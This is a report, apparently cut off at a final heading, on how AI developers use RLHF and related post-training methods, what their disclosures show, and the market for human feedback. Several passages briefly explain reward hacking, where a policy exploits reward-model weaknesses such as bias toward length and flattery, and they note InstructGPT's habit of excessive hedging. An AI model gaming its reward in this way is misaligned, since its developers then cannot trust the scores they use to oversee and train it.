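# How widely AI developers use RLHF, and how far public pipelines lag behind theirs

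## What RLHF is, and what it means to call it adopted or open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's preferences between answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it makes a poor assistant, because it may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers call everything they do to the model after this point post-training. In RLHF, which is one part of post-training, people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well.

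The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the current form of the method to 2017, when researchers trained software agents to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of play. Others applied the method to language models in 2019, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising text. ChatGPT made RLHF famous in 2022, because OpenAI said in its announcement that it had used RLHF to train the model.

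Since then, it has become common to claim that every major AI developer uses RLHF and that people outside those companies have only inferior copies of the process. Both claims are hard to judge as stated, because researchers use "RLHF" for several different procedures and a company can publish one part of its training process while keeping the rest private.

### The InstructGPT process

Most later descriptions of RLHF start from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, working at OpenAI, post-trained GPT-3, the company's large pretrained model at the time, and named the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after testing how well candidates recognised sensitive text and how often their rankings agreed with the researchers'.

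In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 learned to imitate example answers that the contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model was trained on roughly ten times as many comparisons as prompts. The last step needed no new labels. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO limits how much a single update can change the policy, which is the usual name for the model being trained. A developer can repeat the second and third steps with new comparisons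 of the improved model's answers, though most of OpenAI's comparisons came from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but had only been pretrained. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time (plus or minus 3), and 71% of the time (plus or minus 4) when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples. The test prompts came from customers who were already using early InstructGPT models, and Ouyang and colleagues conceded that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, or with a separate group of labellers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The final reinforcement learning run for the largest model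 took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, which must have made the method attractive to anyone who already had a large model.

It is less clear whose preferences the model had learned. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, and to save money the team had only one contractor label most comparisons. Reward models trained on some of the contractors' choices predicted those contractors' preferences 72.4% of the time and other contractors' preferences 69.6% of the time. Both rates are close to the contractors' rate of agreement with each other, so there may not have been much more for the models to learn from the data.

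The written instructions to the labellers also mattered. Labellers had to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The instructions also told them to reward humility about what one knows, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was part of the reason InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to tell.

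### How a comparison becomes a training signal

The reward model rests on a formula for paired comparisons that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.69, so the reward model's predicted probability that a labeller will pick A is 69%. If the labeller picks A, the training loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller picks B, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.31, about 1.17, and training pushes the two scores harder in the other direction.

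Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same result, because comparisons can only determine the differences between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress this point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book. A reward of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and nobody can compare one developer's reward figures with another's.

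In the reinforcement learning step the policy does not simply chase the score. It maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

reward − β × log(probability of the answer under the policy / probability under the starting model).

Suppose an answer has a reward of 2.0, the penalty weight β is 0.1 and the log-ratio is 5, which means the policy is about 148 times as likely to give this answer as the starting model was. The penalty is 0.5, so the net value is 1.5. A second answer, with a reward of 1.7, that both models are equally likely to give has no penalty and so scores higher. OpenAI set β at 0.02 for InstructGPT. With that much weaker penalty, the first answer would have a net value of 1.9 and score higher than the second.

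The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for the labellers, and is reliable only for answers like those they compared. Liu and colleagues explain that without some restraint, the policy may drift into exploiting weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving its answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the policy gains a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

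### What later methods replace

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the penalised objective just described, which has a known best solution for any given reward function: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. One can run this backwards. The reward of an answer must then equal β times its log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since a comparison is always between two answers to the same prompt, that awkward extra term cancels, and the log-ratios can go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the scores:

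loss = −log sigmoid(β × log-ratio of the preferred answer − β × log-ratio of the rejected answer).

If β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are 5 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one, the implied rewards are 0.5 and −0.3. Their difference is 0.8, so the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37, as in the earlier example.

DPO is simpler because a team with a file of comparisons can run it much as it would run supervised fine-tuning. The comparisons may still come from people, but the policy doesn't generate answers during training. It learns from a fixed set of answers that may have come from another model. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and simple dialogue on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They did not test whether this holds for the largest models. Lambert, who has trained open models with both DPO and reinforcement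 learning, thinks that methods based on reinforcement learning still perform better, but admits that the advantage is hard to quantify.

In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human labeller. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a language model to choose the less harmful of two answers in a multiple-choice format, a task Anthropic's crowdworkers had done before. The researchers kept human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one preference model (their name for the reward model) on both kinds of label, and left the reinforcement learning unchanged. When developers first made RLHF work, only human judgements were good enough to use, but the assumption that labels had to come from people "rapidly broke down" as models improved, Lambert writes. Synthetic data is also far cheaper.

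Rubric scoring replaces the overall verdict with a checklist. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual calculation. Each prompt has its own criteria, with positive weights for things a good answer should contain and negative weights for faults, and a model judges whether each criterion is met. The reward is the weight of the merits present plus the weight of the faults avoided, divided by the total weight. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 for the correct dose, 3 for a warning about side effects and −2 for an invented reference. An answer with the correct dose, no warning and no invented reference would earn (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7.

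People may or may not help write such a list. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from reference answers in medicine and science. The training run in *Autorubric* (2026) used about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt and a model as judge. The judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps. A rubric score is still a proxy for quality, and a policy can hack it like any other proxy.

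Verifiable rewards replace judgements of quality with an automatic check. A program runs unit tests on code, or compares a final number with the known answer, and the result is the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the method depends on having a ground truth to check against. It therefore suits mathematics and programming, but it cannot grade writing such as a letter of condolence, which has no single correct answer.

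### Three readings of "uses RLHF"

Because so many parts of RLHF can be replaced, the name has come to cover more methods. Lambert notes that in everyday use it has become "synonymous with multiple overlapping approaches", and his own book includes rejection sampling, in which a reward model picks out the best answers and the language model then merely imitates them. Rafailov and colleagues at one point expand the abbreviation as learning from human "(or AI)" feedback. Saying that a developer "uses RLHF" could therefore mean at least three different things.

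In the strict sense (a), RLHF means training a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then using its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. This is the proper sense of the term, and it is what InstructGPT did. In the preference sense (b), RLHF means training on preferences from any source, human or machine, with any optimizer, including DPO. In the broad sense (c), it means any use of reinforcement learning in post-training, whatever the reward.

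| Procedure | (a) Strict | (b) Preference | (c) Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons, reward model, PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO on human comparisons | No | Yes | No |
| Reward model trained only on AI feedback, then reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on rubric scores | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards | No | No | Yes |

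Anything that meets the strict reading also meets the other two, but the preference reading (b) and the broad reading (c) only overlap. A company that bought human comparisons for DPO and ran reinforcement learning on unit tests would satisfy both (b) and (c) without doing RLHF in the strict sense. A mixed pipeline can meet the strict reading in part. Constitutional AI, for example, uses human labels for helpfulness, so it meets the strict reading for that half of its aims but not for the other. Rubrics are doubtful under (b) because the judge never compares two answers, even if the criteria express somebody's preferences.

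What counts as evidence depends on the reading. A technical report that describes "reinforcement learning" is enough to establish (c) but not (a). An invoice for human comparisons shows that the developer collected human feedback, but not whether it trained a reward model on that feedback, ran DPO on it, or only used it to evaluate finished models. The broad reading is the easiest to satisfy and the least informative about the role of people.

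### What can be public

"Open" can also mean several things. A developer with a complete RLHF process has at least eight things that it could publish or withhold separately, and each would let an outsider do something different.

| Item | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Run the finished model, probe it and train it further |
| Training code | Check how the method works in detail and run it on other data |
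| Prompts | See which tasks the training covered, and collect new answers to them |
| Preference labels | Train a reward model or run DPO, and look for biases in the choices |
| Labeller instructions | Compare what labellers had orders to reward with what the model does |
| Reward model | Score any answer, and search for bad answers with high scores |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Test the model before and after one stage, and so tell what that stage changed |
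| Training logs | Find when a behaviour appeared, and check a repeat run against the original |

A model with open weights may offer only the first item. People often describe such a model as open without qualification, but nobody can tell from the final weights whether a habit like the hedging about pumpkins came from pretraining text, the example answers or the reward model. Telling these sources apart requires intermediate checkpoints, and explaining the habit probably requires the instructions and labels too. An open recipe provides much more, with enough of the data, code and settings for somebody else to repeat the process.

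The InstructGPT paper is detailed but falls well short of a recipe in this sense. It gives the loss functions, batch sizes and penalty weight, along with a long excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluation, and a competent team could write the code from it. But four-fifths of the prompts used to train the reward model, and all of those used in the reinforcement learning step, came from OpenAI's customers, so an outsider without customers has to find or create substitutes.

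Preference labels also lose value when used to train a different model from the one that produced the answers. Lambert reports that comparisons work best when they are on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the model being trained or a close relative, because each family of models has its own patterns of writing. Even genuine public comparisons may therefore help an outsider's model less than fresh ones help the developer's. Lambert adds that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, so the size of this disadvantage is uncertain. Still, part of a developer's advantage is the ability to collect new labels every few weeks, which a single release cannot provide.

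### What would count as mature

People who say that RLHF is universal often also call it mature, a term that is useful only if one can look for signs of maturity. Lambert writes of "the maturity of RLHF as a core method across the field" in the same sentence where he says that many core questions about it remain open.

Routine use across model generations is the easiest to observe. A developer describes the same kind of training for one model after another and does not present it as an experiment. Results are repeatable if a second team with the same recipe and comparable data gets a similar improvement and can predict roughly how large it will be. A mature technique also has known failure modes that practitioners can test for before release.

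Practitioners have had names for RLHF's failures for years, but Lambert's textbook suggests that they still can't reliably prevent them. Reward models tend to favour longer answers and flattery, and a policy that trains for too long against a reward model starts to exploit it. InstructGPT lost ground on several standard language tests. Mixing pretraining text back in helped, but on some tests it recovered only part of the loss. Lambert also finds that remedies for biased preference data vary widely in how well they work.

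Repeatability looks weakest. Lambert describes published results in the field as "often noisy and hard to reproduce across multiple settings", and says that good practice for training reward models is not firmly established and depends on the application. But he is describing the public literature, and a company that has run the process on every model for several years may get much steadier results than outsiders could get by following its publications. If so, RLHF could be mature inside a few firms and immature everywhere else.

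## What AI developers report about their own training

If RLHF works more reliably inside a few companies than in the public literature, the companies' own documents should show signs of it. Developers who release open weights often publish a technical report, a long paper on how they built the model. Developers of closed models are more likely to publish a system card, which is mostly about safety tests. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to fill in a form summarising their training content.

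### Twelve developers and their documents

OpenAI published the loss functions and batch sizes for InstructGPT in 2022, but it now writes much less about preference training. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the EU form for its flagship model, lists web pages, material from partners, user data, synthetic data from older GPT models, and work that vendors and "experienced professionals" produced for training. It doesn't mention preference data or RLHF, but the form has no box for either, so OpenAI could leave them out and still complete it truthfully.

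In a safety overview of the same model, OpenAI lists "our grading during reinforcement learning" among the things it improved. That satisfies the broad reading (c) but leaves open who or what does the grading. In the system card for the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI mentions data that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate", and trainers might be comparing answers, writing examples or setting tasks. (OpenAI was more forthcoming in 2025, when it had to explain a failed update to GPT-4o.)

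Anthropic filled in the same form differently. Its *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among both the texts and the images in the training corpus. Its *System Card* (2026) for the same model adds that workers on data platforms help to improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection". So people still compare answers for Anthropic, and its reinforcement learning uses preference data. Neither passage mentions a reward model, so the strict reading (a) is likely but not certain.

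Three developers of open-weight models give much more detail: NVIDIA in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the Chinese company Zhipu in *GLM-5* (2026). The entry for Meta is older and second-hand. It comes from what Nathan Lambert, the textbook author cited in the previous section, wrote about Llama 3.1 in his newsletter Interconnects in 2024.

In the table, "not stated" means the document in that row doesn't mention the item, so the developer may or may not have used it. "Not checked" means the entry isn't based on any document. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO, and distillation means training one model to copy the outputs of others.

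| Developer | Document | Preference stage | Judge | Optimizer | Amount of preference data | Readings met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU form for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Reinforcement learning (from the safety overview) | Not stated | (c) |
| Anthropic | EU form and training section of the system card for Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Yes | People; any model judges not stated | Reinforcement learning; algorithm not stated | Not stated | (b) and (c); (a) likely |
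| NVIDIA | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, October 2026, section on alignment | Yes, under the name RLHF | Generative reward model, scoring by rubric | Reinforcement learning, much as for Nemotron 3 Ultra | Not stated | (b) and (c); (a) if people made the new comparisons |
| DeepSeek | *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 | Replaced by rubric scoring | The model under training, guided by rubrics | GRPO, then distillation | "Minimal" human annotations; no number | (c); (b) doubtful |
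| Zhipu | *GLM-5*, February 2026 | Not stated | Rules, reward models and model judges | Variant of GRPO, then distillation | Not stated | (c) |
| Meta | Llama 3.1, 2024, through Interconnects; newer models not checked | Yes | People | Rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning, DPO | Six rounds; number of comparisons not checked | (b) |
| Google, Amazon, Mistral, xAI, Alibaba, Moonshot | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

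Half the developers are unchecked, but the table still shows that not every developer uses RLHF, if DeepSeek's account of its training is accurate. Some of the rows are already out of date. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index of the EU forms, includes newer models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5) and Meta (the Muse family).

Zhipu's row shows why a developer's silence should be interpreted carefully. The company used reward models in its last reinforcement learning stage, very possibly trained on people's comparisons. But in describing that stage, Zhipu doesn't explain where the training data came from, so (a) and (b) remain open.

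### Llama 2 and Llama 3: buying comparisons in rounds

For some years, people new to RLHF followed a rule of thumb of about 10,000 good example answers and 100,000 comparisons, which Lambert himself had often repeated. In 2024 he wrote in Interconnects that the papers behind it, including InstructGPT, had become poor guides to what companies did, and he used Meta's Llama models to describe the newer practice.

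Meta trained Llama 2 in five rounds of RLHF, starting from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. People compared the model's answers, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. It then trained the model with both rejection sampling and PPO. The improved model wrote the next answers for people to compare. Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2 in his textbook, so each round of training presumably used data from two or three stages.

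Developers trained in rounds for practical as well as technical reasons. Annotation companies deliver comparisons in batches, so developers can do a small training run on an early batch to check whether the data is helping before they spend the whole budget. Working in rounds also keeps the comparisons close to on-policy, meaning that the compared responses come from a model similar to the one being trained. In 2024, nobody knew whether additional rounds would eventually stop being useful.

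Meta trained Llama 3.1 with six rounds of preference collection and a relatively simple loop of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A member of the post-training team said this loop gave the best results and also suited the organisation, because people working on coding or mathematics could do so independently and feed their data into the same process.

Lambert used rumours and figures for Llama 2 to estimate that Meta had probably spent $10–20 million or more on preference data. The estimate covers the final model and may leave out much of the experimentation. Meta has not confirmed it, and it could be far from the true figure.

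Llama 2 meets the strict reading (a), but Llama 3.1 doesn't, because none of the three steps in its loop is reinforcement learning. Meta, one of the best-known buyers of human preferences, stopped doing RLHF in the strict sense but kept collecting preferences. Both its staff and Lambert still call the process RLHF, so a count of adopters based on who uses the term will include Llama 3.1.

Other companies had arrived at similar processes by then. NVIDIA's Nemotron 340B went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and four of preference training with a variant of DPO. Apple combined human preferences, rejection sampling and its own reinforcement learning algorithm over several rounds. It also found that the best model after supervised fine-tuning did not become the best after RLHF, so a team can't optimize each stage separately. Lambert thought it rare for industrial methods to agree so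 closely.

### NVIDIA: RLHF after verifiable rewards

By 2026, preference training is accompanied by much more reinforcement learning of other kinds. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the order NVIDIA uses. The main stage trains on many kinds of task at once with verifiable rewards, because the full mixture helps keep the model from getting worse at one task while it improves at another. Software engineering has a separate stage afterward, since each attempt at a programming job takes much longer to generate and would hold up the other tasks. NVIDIA then applies RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and "overall interaction quality". Finally, it repairs a component that predicts several tokens ahead, keeping the rest of the model frozen.

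The RLHF stage has also changed since InstructGPT. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA describes using a generative reward model, a language model that reads two answers and writes an assessment of them, instead of a network that only outputs a number. NVIDIA trained this reward model with reinforcement learning too. It predicts which answer people preferred and how helpful each one was, and its reward depends on how closely these predictions match recorded judgements and whether it follows the required format. Each update uses 1,024 assessments, eight for each of 128 prompts. The recorded judgements came from NVIDIA's human preference dataset HelpSteer3, votes on the public model-comparison site Arena, and synthetic safety data.

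NVIDIA chose this design because several recent papers had found that generative reward models handle unfamiliar answers better than Bradley–Terry models do, which reduces the risk of reward hacking. The generative model is still a reward model trained largely on people's comparisons, so Nemotron 3 Nano meets the strict reading (a), apart from the synthetic part of the data.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives more detail on how such a judge trains the policy. The policy writes several answers to a prompt and the judge compares every possible pair. The compute required rises quickly with the number of answers; 16 answers, for example, would need 120 comparisons. The researchers adjust the scores for length and give a bonus to concise answers that are good enough. Without a correction of this kind, the policy's answers tend to get longer rapidly, because reward models are biased towards length.

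The model can answer with or without reasoning at length first. The developers report that using RLHF in both modes slightly improved results on some benchmarks but made the model significantly worse at following instructions, so they used it only in the reasoning mode.

For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly with RLHF. The name suggests that the finished model then learned from this teacher. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the judge now compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, instead of comparing the policy's answers with one another. The reward is the average of several rubric scores rather than one overall mark. This holds every answer to the same standard, though the comparison will probably discriminate less well once the policy beats Gemma on most prompts. NVIDIA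 also added newly collected preference data, so it evidently didn't think its existing data was enough.

### Zhipu and DeepSeek: model judges and distillation

Zhipu's GLM-5 starts from supervised fine-tuning on chat, reasoning and programming. Reinforcement learning on reasoning comes next, with mathematics, science, code and problems that need tools. Each answer gets a reward of 0 or 1 from a judge model or an automatic evaluation. The optimizer is a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares an answer with other answers to the same prompt:

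advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Zhipu trained GLM-5 with groups of 32 answers to each prompt. If 8 of the 32 answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 32 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This is presumably one reason Zhipu picked problems that its previous model rarely solved but stronger models could.

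Zhipu also dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model in this stage, to speed up improvement. An automatic check of a final answer is harder to exploit than a learned quality score, so the penalty may matter less here than it did for InstructGPT.

After further reinforcement learning on programming and web search, which used more than 10,000 software environments, the model goes through what Zhipu calls general RL. This stage aims for correct answers, "emotional intelligence", and quality in particular tasks such as writing and translation. According to *GLM-5*, Zhipu combines three kinds of reward because each has a weakness. Rules are precise, but few qualities can be written as rules. Reward models that output a number give steady signals, but are easier for the policy to exploit. Generative judges are harder to exploit, but their judgments vary more.

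In this stage, Zhipu adds answers written by human experts because models that learn only from model-written text drift towards a recognisable style, "often verbose, formulaic, or lacking the nuance of skilled human writing". At the end, distillation from the model's own earlier checkpoints restores skills it lost during training.

For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, each with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO in its own field. Rules and test cases provide the rewards where answers are easy to check. For tasks that are harder to check, DeepSeek writes that developers have traditionally relied on RLHF, which uses extensive human annotation to train a reward model that outputs a number. DeepSeek says it has stopped using such reward models. Instead, the policy itself acts as a generative judge and scores answers by rubric, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning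 to improve its judging and answering together.

DeepSeek then merges the specialists by distillation. The new model writes an answer, and at each word training compares its probabilities for the next word with those of the relevant specialists:

loss = sum over specialists of (weight × divergence between the new model and the specialist).

Suppose the new merged model gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each, while the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and training reduces it by moving the new model's probabilities towards the specialist's. DeepSeek compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because approximations that needed less computation made training unstable. For its previous model, it used a mixed round of reinforcement learning instead. No judge scores the new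 model's answers at this stage, so people's preferences can shape it only through the specialists.

DeepSeek argues that a model that can reason about an answer is a robust judge of it, and can generalise from "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". But a model that judges its own answers may miss the same errors it missed when writing them. DeepSeek claims "superior performance" for the method, but where it makes the claim it gives neither the number of annotations nor a comparison with the reward models it gave up.

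### How the human share has changed

Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3 at Meta, said on the podcast *Latent Space* in 2024 that "RLHF is so much more scalable. It costs less, it's easier". According to Interconnects, he added that he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preference data. Two years later, DeepSeek used very few human annotations of any kind, which looks like a complete reversal.

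The contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because Scialom was choosing between paying people to compare answers and paying them to write example answers, rather than between human and model judges. He neglected examples partly because models had begun to write better ones than people did, and that reason also applies to judging once models become good enough at it.

Developers replaced human-written examples first. When Lambert described the standard recipe in 2024, preference data was the only human data left in it. NVIDIA had already tried to replace that too, using a large amount of synthetic data for Nemotron 340B, but few people thought the result was as good as Llama 3.1. In 2026, Zhipu and DeepSeek both use model judges for a large part of the scoring, and NVIDIA has added rubrics to a preference stage that still collects new comparisons.

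InstructGPT already used a reward model for all the scoring during reinforcement learning, so the important change is in where the scoring model's standards come from. OpenAI's came from contractors' rankings, and NVIDIA's came mostly from human comparisons, at least for Nemotron 3 Nano. DeepSeek's come from rubrics, a few annotations, and what the model had already learned about good answers. That earlier learning presumably includes a good deal of human opinion from pretraining text, but nobody selected the people who wrote that text or gave them instructions.

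Meanwhile, people have taken on the work of creating training data and tasks. Zhipu developed mathematics and science problems with annotation companies. OpenAI had professionals create data that represents real office work. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on five sets of tasks that experts had built for the data company Surge AI, on subjects such as software engineering and reading business documents. An expert who builds a task decides what the model should be able to do, and perhaps what counts as success, but doesn't have to choose between two of the model's answers.

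Anthropic is harder to classify. In its 2022 Constitutional AI method, a model did some of the judging and people did the rest. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that post-training aimed to produce behaviour in line with "the values described in Claude's constitution", which the company has published. The card's short section on training doesn't explain how the constitution is used. A model might judge answers by it, as in the 2022 method, or human workers might have instructions based on it, or both. The card mentions "preference selection" by crowd workers, but this shows only that people have some part in the process.

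No developer in the table gives a ratio of human to machine judgements. Lambert, who follows the subject closely, writes that the exact balance in the latest models is unknown. The technical reports show fairly clearly which way the balance has shifted, but not by how much.

### Replaced, or one stage among several

DeepSeek offers the strongest case that RLHF is being replaced. It names RLHF, describes it as the traditional approach, and explains what it uses instead. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* calls reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards "a standard stage of post-training". Human labels are slow to collect and become outdated as the model changes, whereas a model judge is always available and improves along with the policy. A developer that can get equally good results without human labels has little reason to keep buying them.

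NVIDIA's practice supports the view that RLHF has just become one stage among several. Its largest stage of training uses verifiable rewards, but a separate RLHF stage follows, for a purpose that unit tests can't serve. Anthropic still lists preference data among its training content. Lambert argues that preference data carries so much information that other methods would struggle to replace it. Zhipu's trouble with formulaic prose also suggests that developers lose something when they remove people from the process entirely, although its remedy was human writing rather than human comparisons.

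Much of the disagreement over whether developers still use RLHF is about what counts as RLHF. All three open-weight developers still train their policies against a learned judge of quality where there is no automatic check. DeepSeek does this even though it has removed most of the human labels and the separate reward model. People who care about the engineering will see a new version of the same method, while those who care about whose preferences shape the model will see a replacement, because it doesn't require anyone to choose between answers.

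These documents indicate that NVIDIA uses RLHF as one stage among several, and Anthropic probably does too. They also indicate that DeepSeek has replaced RLHF, at least under the strict reading. OpenAI and Zhipu could be in either group. None of the three companies that describe their pipelines in detail fits the old picture of RLHF as the only form of reinforcement learning for language models.

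### What a reader can check

Developers know things about their training that nobody else does, and NVIDIA, for example, is unlikely to have invented an RLHF stage. But developers also choose what to include, and they publish when they have a product to sell. Anthropic releases a system card with each new model, and OpenAI last updated its form for GPT-6 Astra the day before it put the model on the European market. These documents are therefore better evidence that developers use a method than that it works as well as they claim.

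The amount of preference data is particularly hard to confirm. The EU form only requires a range for each kind of data, and for text both OpenAI and Anthropic ticked the highest, more than 10 trillion tokens. A million comparisons at 1,000 tokens each would be a billion tokens, or at most 0.01% of such a corpus, so a developer could multiply its preference data by ten without changing its answer on the form. Anthropic also writes that conversations "may be used" for training if users send feedback on them, for example with the thumbs buttons, but this doesn't show how much of its preference data comes from such feedback.

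Sometimes it isn't clear which model a description covers. AIAL objects in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that Google has used a single document for the "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", although it trained those models in significantly different ways. A statement about the whole family can't establish that a particular model had a preference stage.

Developers' claims about the effects of their training are also hard to check. NVIDIA judged the improvement from its alignment teacher on an internal chat benchmark, which outsiders can't run. Zhipu reports "stable and significant gains" in every field of its reasoning stage, but gives no figures with the claim. Lambert complained in 2024 that most industry papers neglected the data, even though their authors said it mattered most.

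A more convincing test would change one thing at a time. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* points out that most published recipes train on mixtures of datasets, which shows what the mixture adds but not what any one part does. It reports training the same open model on each of the five Surge datasets separately and running the same tests on the original and trained versions, with a 95% interval for every gain. Training on the software engineering tasks raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a programming benchmark, from 86.9% to 92.1%.

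To do the same for a developer's preference stage, an outsider would need intermediate checkpoints from before and after it. Anthropic saves checkpoints at various points in training and tests some of them internally, but unless it specifies otherwise, the results in the system card are for the final one.

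## What the market for human feedback shows

AI developers buy much of their human feedback from outside companies. These companies have their own customers, investors and workers, so they leave evidence about training that doesn't depend on what developers choose to publish. Scale AI, which supplied some of the labellers for InstructGPT, is one of the older sellers. Surge AI started in 2020. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruiting platform and moved into training data after AI developers kept asking it to find them professionals.

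### Who produced the figures

Mercor's sales are the best documented. Cory Weinberg and Julia Hornstein reported on them from financial documents in July 2026, in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the first-half revenue, or some $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

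Gross revenue is everything customers pay, before Mercor pays its contractors. Contractors receive about two-thirds of it, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting. That comes to about $410 million in six months, or $2.3 million a day. Other accounts make this plausible for a company growing so fast. In February, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that it paid contractors more than $1 million a day, in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report. By April it was paying them over $1.5 million a day, according to Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*.

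A much larger number, "at least $17 billion", comes from Dimitri Zabelin, an analyst at PitchBook, which sells data on private companies. Gold says this is what the industry providing reinforcement learning services to AI labs is worth, but doesn't specify whether it means a year's sales or the value of the companies. It looks high for annual sales. Inc. Russia, relaying TechCrunch, reports annualised gross revenue of $2 billion for Mercor, over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for micro1. Adding about $2 billion for Surge and Scale combined, from reports of their 2024 revenue, gives between $5 billion and $6 billion. The estimate also looks low for the total value of the companies, since Meta's investment in 2025 valued Scale alone at more than $29 billion. It is probably best taken as a sign that the industry is worth billions.

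The figure for China is third-hand. Anna Tong reported in Forbes in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes got this estimate from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers data labelling in general. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that China accounted for about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue and half of the $100 million in annual revenue at AfterQuery, a smaller firm. At Mercor's June rate of sales, the two firms would together earn about $90 million a year from Chinese customers. Most of the $500 million would then have to go to Surge, Turing and other firms.

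The companies making these purchases include Google and Alibaba, whose training documents are unchecked in the table above. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold Alibaba simulated environments for software engineering. But if unit tests provide the score in these environments, the purchase shows only that Alibaba uses reinforcement learning in the broad sense (c).

### What the workers do

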